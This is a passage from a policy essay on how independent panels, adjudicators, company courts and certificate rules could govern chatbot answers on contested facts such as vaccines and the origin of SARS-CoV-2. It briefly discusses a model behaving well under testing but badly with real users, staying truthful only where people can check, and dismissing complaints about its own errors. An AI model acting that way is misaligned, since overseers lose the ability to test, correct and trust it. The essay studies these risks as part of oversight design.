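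Competing models share the main strength of rival panels, which is that no single mistake or takeover affects every answer. Companies would also have a reason to expose each other's errors, and models could treat the minimum wage or nuclear power differently without any of them being unreasonable.

The plan works less well for settled facts, because a model's mistakes also affect people who never chose it. Measles stops spreading only when about 95% of people are immune. Suppose 96% of parents in a town would normally vaccinate their children. One in ten of them uses a chatbot that describes a link between the vaccine and autism as an open question, and a fifth of these users decide against the vaccine. Vaccination falls to about 94%, and measles can spread again.

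Competition may also favor models that tell people what they want to hear. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* cites the philosopher Daniel Williams, who argues that something like a market supplies attractive justifications for false beliefs. If people who doubt a claim choose a model that casts doubt on it and everyone else chooses another, few people will see the two disagree, and open argument can correct mistakes only if people hear more than one side.

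People may also have less choice of model than it seems, since many will use whichever one comes with their phone or their employer pays for. And if several models were trained on much the same text, their agreement is weak evidence, just as a follower who repeats his leader's opinion adds no evidence for it.

Disclosure could deal with part of this if companies also had to explain where their models depart from independent bodies' findings, as suggested earlier for rejected verdicts. If a company's model presented the autism question as open, the company would have to say so beside a summary of the studies that found no link. Some customers would still choose that model, but journalists and rival companies would know which claim to challenge.

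## How would a verdict reach the model's answers, and what if the model knows more than the panel?

A company that agreed to follow an independent body would still have to turn each verdict into thousands of differently worded answers. No major AI company does this today. Three proposals each cover part of this task, and the claims about vaccines and the origin of SARS-CoV-2 show what the proposals leave out.

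### Adjudicators, company courts and certificates

Evans and colleagues propose that certifiers test a model before its release and adjudicators rule on complaints afterwards. The adjudicators would look for negligent falsehoods, which are false statements that a system should have noticed were likely to be false. They could judge this by comparing the statement with what other models say in the same situation. Suppose an AI salesman claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only the type called UVB. If nearly every other sales system would describe the hat more accurately, or admit that it didn't know, the claim is a negligent falsehood.

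The comparison fails if all the models have learned the same mistake, because then none looks negligent. The adjudicators could build their own model to compare against, but that would be expensive. The standard also only prohibits statements, and a model is nearly always allowed to stay silent, so adjudicators could stop a chatbot from saying that vaccines cause autism but couldn't make it say that vaccines don't cause autism.

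*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes a court inside each AI company. A user who objects to an answer would press a button and explain why in a few sentences. An AI system would filter out most complaints, keeping those where the company's rules are unclear or conflict and the answer matters to many users. Five to seven full-time staff would choose cases from these, invite written arguments from the public and publish rulings with their reasons. The company would then train its next model on the rulings and let current models look them up.

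This court would interpret rules and values. Darmon and Reed start with a model that discovers its client is falsifying groundwater reports and must decide whether to alert anyone. The same judges could sensibly rule on how a model should treat a health agency that contradicts most of the studies. But they would have no special ability to work out where a virus came from, and they would be employees of the company whose answers were in dispute. Darmon and Reed want the judges to work at the company because they need technical knowledge and only the company can retrain the model, but are open to outside or elected judges later.

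*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that a model assert or deny a claim on a high-stakes subject only if it can produce a "certificate", meaning evidence and calculations that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Otherwise the model would have to answer "Undetermined" and give the reason.

In his example, people ask a chatbot whether a minister took bribes. The system can't score the evidence exactly, so it gives a range between 0 and 1. An outside authority has set the threshold for asserting the claim at 0.7. After the first press reports, the range is 0.42 to 0.81, which includes the threshold, so the chatbot answers "Undetermined". A congressional report then raises the range to 0.76 to 0.84, so the chatbot may assert that the minister was corrupt. If the report had cleared him, the range might have been 0.12 to 0.29, and the chatbot could have denied the claim.

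The example is flawed because it uses one threshold to decide both when to assert a claim and when to deny it. Suppose the evidence for a laboratory escape scores between 0.2 and 0.4. The whole range is below 0.7, so the rule returns "Denied", although nobody has shown that the virus came from anywhere else. This means only that the evidence falls short of the threshold, but most users would take it to mean "false". Two thresholds would solve the problem. For example, the model could assert a claim above 0.95, deny it below 0.05 and call everything in between undetermined.

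| Proposal | Who decides | What they decide | Weakness on contested facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Outside adjudicators and certifiers | Whether a statement is a negligent falsehood | Cannot make a model state a settled claim |
| Darmon and Reed | Company staff | How the company's rules apply | The judges are neither independent nor experts on the facts |
| Jülich | Outside authorities set the standard and the system applies it | Whether the model may state a claim flatly | A company can make "Undetermined" too easy to reach |

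Jülich acknowledges that a company could narrow the range of questions its system covers, or allow so little computing time that the system never finds a certificate. He therefore wants outside auditors to be able to check these settings, and the company to log how often the system abstains for each reason.

The proposals would work better together. An independent body could decide the facts, a company court could decide how a verdict applies to unusual questions, and outside certifiers could test the result.

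### From complaint to answer

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that the CDC has not ruled out a link between the measles vaccine and autism, and the parent reports the answer. Other users complain that the same chatbot calls the COVID-19 lab-leak theory a conspiracy theory. The panel considers both claims.

The body first has to make each claim precise. On vaccines, it should name the products, since the evidence is stronger for the MMR vaccine than for some others. "Escaped from a laboratory" could mean that scientists engineered the virus, or that a researcher caught a natural virus from a sample. The body might find the first unlikely and the second unresolved.

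Each verdict needs a level of confidence, perhaps in the IPCC's terms, and a finding of "open" also needs a reason. Jülich distinguishes four: the public evidence is too weak, the question or its sources fall outside the system's declared scope, the system's own calculation is inconclusive, or the system ran out of computing budget. The laboratory claim would be open because the evidence is weak, and the chatbot could add which records from China are missing. A user would learn much less from "Undetermined" alone, and might suspect the company of avoiding the subject.

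The body could then approve a sentence for each verdict, but few users will ask a question that the sentence answers directly. A parent might ask, "Should I wait until my son is talking before he has the MMR?" The question doesn't mention autism, though the parent may well be thinking of it. The body should therefore publish examples of good and bad answers with each verdict, including true statements that mislead. When a sentence has two meanings, Evans and colleagues suggest weighing each by how likely listeners are to understand it that way.

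The company can apply the verdict in three ways. It can add a line to the model's written rules. This is quick, and outsiders can easily read the line, but 1,000 such lines would be hard for a model to follow. The company can also train the model on example answers, which should help with questions nobody anticipated. But training is slow to reverse, and a model trained to disregard the CDC on autism might start to discount the agency's measles figures too. Or the company can keep verdicts in a database that the model searches before answering. An editor can correct an entry in minutes, and users can see the entry behind an answer, but the model still has to match a question about a toddler's speech to the entry on autism.

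For vaccines, the company should probably use both training and the database, because the verdict is unlikely to change and many parents will ask indirectly. For the origin of the virus, the database is safer. If someone published the records of early patients in Wuhan, the verdict could change within weeks, but a model trained on the old verdict might keep repeating it until the company retrained the model.

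Anyone with new evidence should be able to appeal. Jülich wants the rules to specify who may ask for a new check and what they may challenge. A new page on a government website would not reopen the vaccine verdict unless it cited new evidence, but the patient records from Wuhan would reopen the other verdict immediately. Evans and colleagues would mark many judgements as provisional and keep re-examining them even if nobody appealed. They would also reverse a penalty, where possible, if the statement later turned out to be true. Each verdict would lapse on a fixed date to guard against capture, and the company would then have to remove it from the training examples as well as the database.

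### Would the answer stay the same?

A company sells the same model through several products and changes them often, so a verdict could reach some users and miss others. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, from four rounds of tests on more than 25 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok between October 2025 and February 2026.

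They asked each model to rate the scientific reliability of three statements from 0 to 100. One was a basic account of natural selection, which deserves a score near 100. Another was the claim that parents who build up their muscles have children with stronger muscles, which deserves a score near 0. The main statement was that migration erodes an evolutionary benefit. Its reasoning started from accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives and extended them to whole ethnic groups. Biologists reject that extension because people within an ethnic group differ genetically about as much as people from different groups.

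The researchers gave each statement to a model up to 30 times through its API, the connection programmers use to build a model into their own software. They also typed the statements into the companies' websites, using two accounts for each model. Every model handled the two simple statements well, with averages of 95 to 100 for natural selection and 0 to 5 for inherited muscles.

The main statement produced much larger differences. In the November round, the "Fast" versions of Grok, which power the default chatbot on X, gave it 70 to 75 through the API when their step-by-step reasoning was off. Models from other companies averaged 15 to 45. Scores also changed between dates and between the API and the website:

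| Model | Date | Average through the API | Average on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Late October to 3 November 2025 | 25 | 33 (from 10 to 92) |
| Grok 4 | 8–11 November 2025 | 25 | 71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Late November 2025 | 75 | 72 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | February 2026 | 75 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 15 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 20 | 21 |

In the first two rows, Grok's website went from erratic answers to steady approval in about a week. On 7 November, Elon Musk had shared a post about a change to Grok's standing instructions, but xAI published no explanation. The 5.5 in February comes from thirteen answers of 0 and two of 40 and 42, which Scarso and colleagues interpret as a malfunction rather than a considered rejection.

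Good behaviour also disappeared quietly. On the website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times to score the main statement, saying that a number would lend the statement scientific credibility, but through the API it gave a score of 25. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. In the researchers' tests, later versions of both models always gave a score. That isn't clearly a step backwards for Claude, because its later versions gave the statement only 15.

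Scarso and colleagues tested one piece of pseudo-science and asked for a single number without an explanation. A score of 40 could be a compromise between the statement's sound opening and its unsound conclusion, and a model could have explained that in a normal answer. The companies had also not agreed to follow any verdict, so the study measures how much answers vary when nobody has tried to fix them. The two simple statements, both settled and not politically charged, got stable scores everywhere. The vaccine claim is settled but politically charged, so its scores could be stable or could vary.

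Certifiers would therefore have to test every product separately, and again whenever its model or instructions change. If a chatbot contradicts a verdict in one answer in 20, asking it 59 questions about that verdict gives a 95% chance of catching at least one contradiction. If it does so in one answer in 1,000, the same chance requires about 3,000 questions. Testing two products on 1,000 verdicts would require 118,000 answers at the first rate and 6 million at the second, so software would have to grade almost all of them.

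A model could also behave well in a test and badly with real users. Evans and colleagues suggest checking the first few hundred real conversations after release, with the users' consent. They also suggest searching for the worst answers, because a low average error rate can hide a few serious falsehoods.

### Five hundred verdicts a year

Hearing the claims may be a bigger bottleneck than testing the answers. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, or about 50 a year. At that pace, a body with a register of 1,000 claims would review each one every 20 years. Reviewing them every two years would require 500 verdicts a year. Even if one hearing could settle five related claims, the body would need to hold about two hearings a week.

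Darmon and Reed think a court for AI can avoid the Board's problems. They blame the Board's slowness partly on its famous, part-time members and on disputes over who was in charge. User Rights, a private body that hears similar appeals under European law, reviews several thousand cases a year by hiring quickly and using modern tools. But deciding whether a post broke a platform's rules usually takes far less work than weighing decades of studies on the minimum wage.

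Their main reply is that a court for AI needs few rulings. Each of the Board's decisions applied only to nearly identical posts, but a model can learn a principle from a few well-explained examples and apply it elsewhere. They cite research from Meta and Anthropic in which models trained on a few very good examples applied moral norms to quite different cases.

This reply works well for values but only partly for facts. A ruling on vaccines could teach a model to give more weight to many independent studies than to one agency's change of wording, which would also help with questions about fluoride or food dyes. But the model would still need evidence specific to each new claim, such as whether SARS-CoV-2 came from a laboratory.

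The body could still save time by using the model's ability to generalise. Evans and colleagues propose several tiers of evaluation, in which cheap software predicts what a full investigation would conclude and people investigate only the doubtful cases. If software trained on past verdicts handled 90% of the 500 annual reviews, 50 would remain for hearings, about as many as the Oversight Board managed.

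The other 450 would need checking, because if the software were wrong on 5% of them, it would produce about 22 bad verdicts a year and nobody would know which ones. The body could reserve 25 of its 50 hearings for claims picked at random from the 450. At that error rate, it would have a 72% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first year, and after a few years it would have a fair estimate of the actual rate. Without the random hearings, the only evidence that the software was right would be its own confidence.

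### When the model is the better judge

Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that evaluators should understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they evaluate. Otherwise, when a model makes a claim they can't verify, penalising it would deprive users of the model's better understanding, while accepting it would let the model lie freely. This hardly mattered at the time, because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question.

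That is no longer true in parts of medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The researchers compared it with generalist doctors on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A Korean report by 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the results:

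| Who made the diagnosis | Correct on the difficult cases |
|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% |
| Doctors with textbooks and internet search | 36% |
| Doctors without references | 22% |

The system scored 80% on US emergency cases, and the doctors scored 47%. If doctors like these could overrule the system whenever they disagreed, accuracy on the difficult cases would fall from 83% to 36%. A panel of citizens would presumably do worse than the doctors.

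The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors, who worked alone, while hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not show whether patients would do better, and Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital to study the system with real patients. But the gap between the system and doctors will probably grow. Сизов's Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) says that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, so the system should get better whenever they do.

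Human judges can still be useful despite these results, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can order the right test once the system names it. So evaluators don't need to understand a topic as well as the model does if they have a reliable way to check its answer.

Mathematics has the most reliable way to check a claim. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but their proof had too many cases for anyone to check comfortably by hand. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had written a version that a proof-checking program could verify. Such a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or an AI model wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English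 sentence. After that, a chatbot can state the theorem as fact without needing a panel's verdict.

None of the four test claims can be settled this way. A program could verify the arithmetic in all 31 studies of vaccines and autism, but not whether doctors had diagnosed the children correctly. A better model might extract more evidence about the origin of the virus from the published genomes, but it couldn't read unreleased records. The minimum wage is probably the hardest case. A model might one day analyse the employment data better than any economist, but no test could confirm its answer the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis.

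Jülich's rule would resolve the dilemma by accepting the loss to users. If the model can't give grounds that others can check, it may not state the claim as fact, however often it turns out to be right. A gentler version would let the model give its conclusion as its own assessment, alongside its record on similar questions. Economists could build such a record by asking the model to predict the effect of a state's next minimum-wage rise before the data came in, and comparing its forecasts with their own.

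Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, would similarly make trust in an AI system depend on demonstrated competence, on whether others can prove it wrong, and on good intellectual habits. They also warn that human review of AI's work could become obsolete. A model's track record would then help people decide whether to trust it, but only up to a point, because Evans and colleagues consider it very unclear whether a model trained to be truthful on questions people can check would stay truthful on the rest. Citizens would also have to decide how much proof is enough.

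### Should AI help the panel?

A panel that knows less than the model could ask it for help with briefing members, running the discussion or judging the evidence.

AI can already write briefings quickly. Mowbray, in *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, asked an earlier version of ChatGPT for briefing material and got clear, balanced summaries of the arguments about assisted dying. But it tended to agree with whoever was asking, offered no personal stories and often cited sources that did not exist. Today's models invent fewer sources, and human checkers make mistakes too. Mowbray gave the UK government's Net Zero Strategy as an example of an invented source, but the government published it in October 2021.

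*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's minds in the way a deliberative poll does. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, drawn from 65 in four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls among people who discussed policy, but the researchers found no such pattern in the travel group.

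This is encouraging for AI briefings, but the proposals were about policy, so the experiment can't show whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not clearly change after the chats. Meeting people who disagree may help narrow that gap more than reading a good summary does.

The six models also had very similar effects on people's views. Organisers who want several independent briefings therefore may not get them by using a different company's model for each, since the models may share the same mistakes. It would be safer to have a model check a human-written briefing for errors and omissions, and let the opposing experts respond to what it found.

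Using AI to run the discussion could put people off joining. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments, translating or checking facts. Each person read six descriptions, three with a human in charge of the task and three with AI. When AI did the task, people were less willing to join the discussion (by 0.30 points on the survey's scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected the discussion to be of lower quality (by 0.29 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations). Both differences were fairly small.

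The distrust varied by task and by person. People disliked AI summarising and organising arguments, the tasks organisers most hope to give it, but rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking. People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI showed little or no distrust. If a panel advertised that AI would run its meetings, it might therefore attract too many AI enthusiasts. That imbalance would be especially harmful on a panel that decides what chatbots say. Organisers could add a quota for attitudes to AI, or use human moderators.

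The participants only read about these discussions, and experience might change their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention an earlier study in which people were more satisfied with AI facilitation than human facilitation. But people deciding whether to accept an invitation usually haven't experienced AI facilitation either.

Letting the model judge is the riskiest option, because it would help set its own baseline. If training has taught a model that a false claim is true, the model will rate the evidence for it as strong, and its next version will learn from the resulting verdict. The same problem can arise earlier, when nobody thinks of the model as a judge. In Darmon and Reed's court, AI filters complaints about its own answers. A model that is confidently wrong about vaccines may treat a parent's complaint as clear-cut and dismiss it, so its most confident mistakes would be the least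 likely to reach a human.

The body could reduce this risk by sending a random sample of dismissed complaints to human staff and having a rival company's model filter the rest. It could also test an AI system on old disputes, as suggested earlier, showing it only what people knew at the time. Today's internet already contains the answers to those disputes, such as the finding that bacteria cause ulcers, so the body would need either a model trained only on older texts or disputes settled after the model's training ended.
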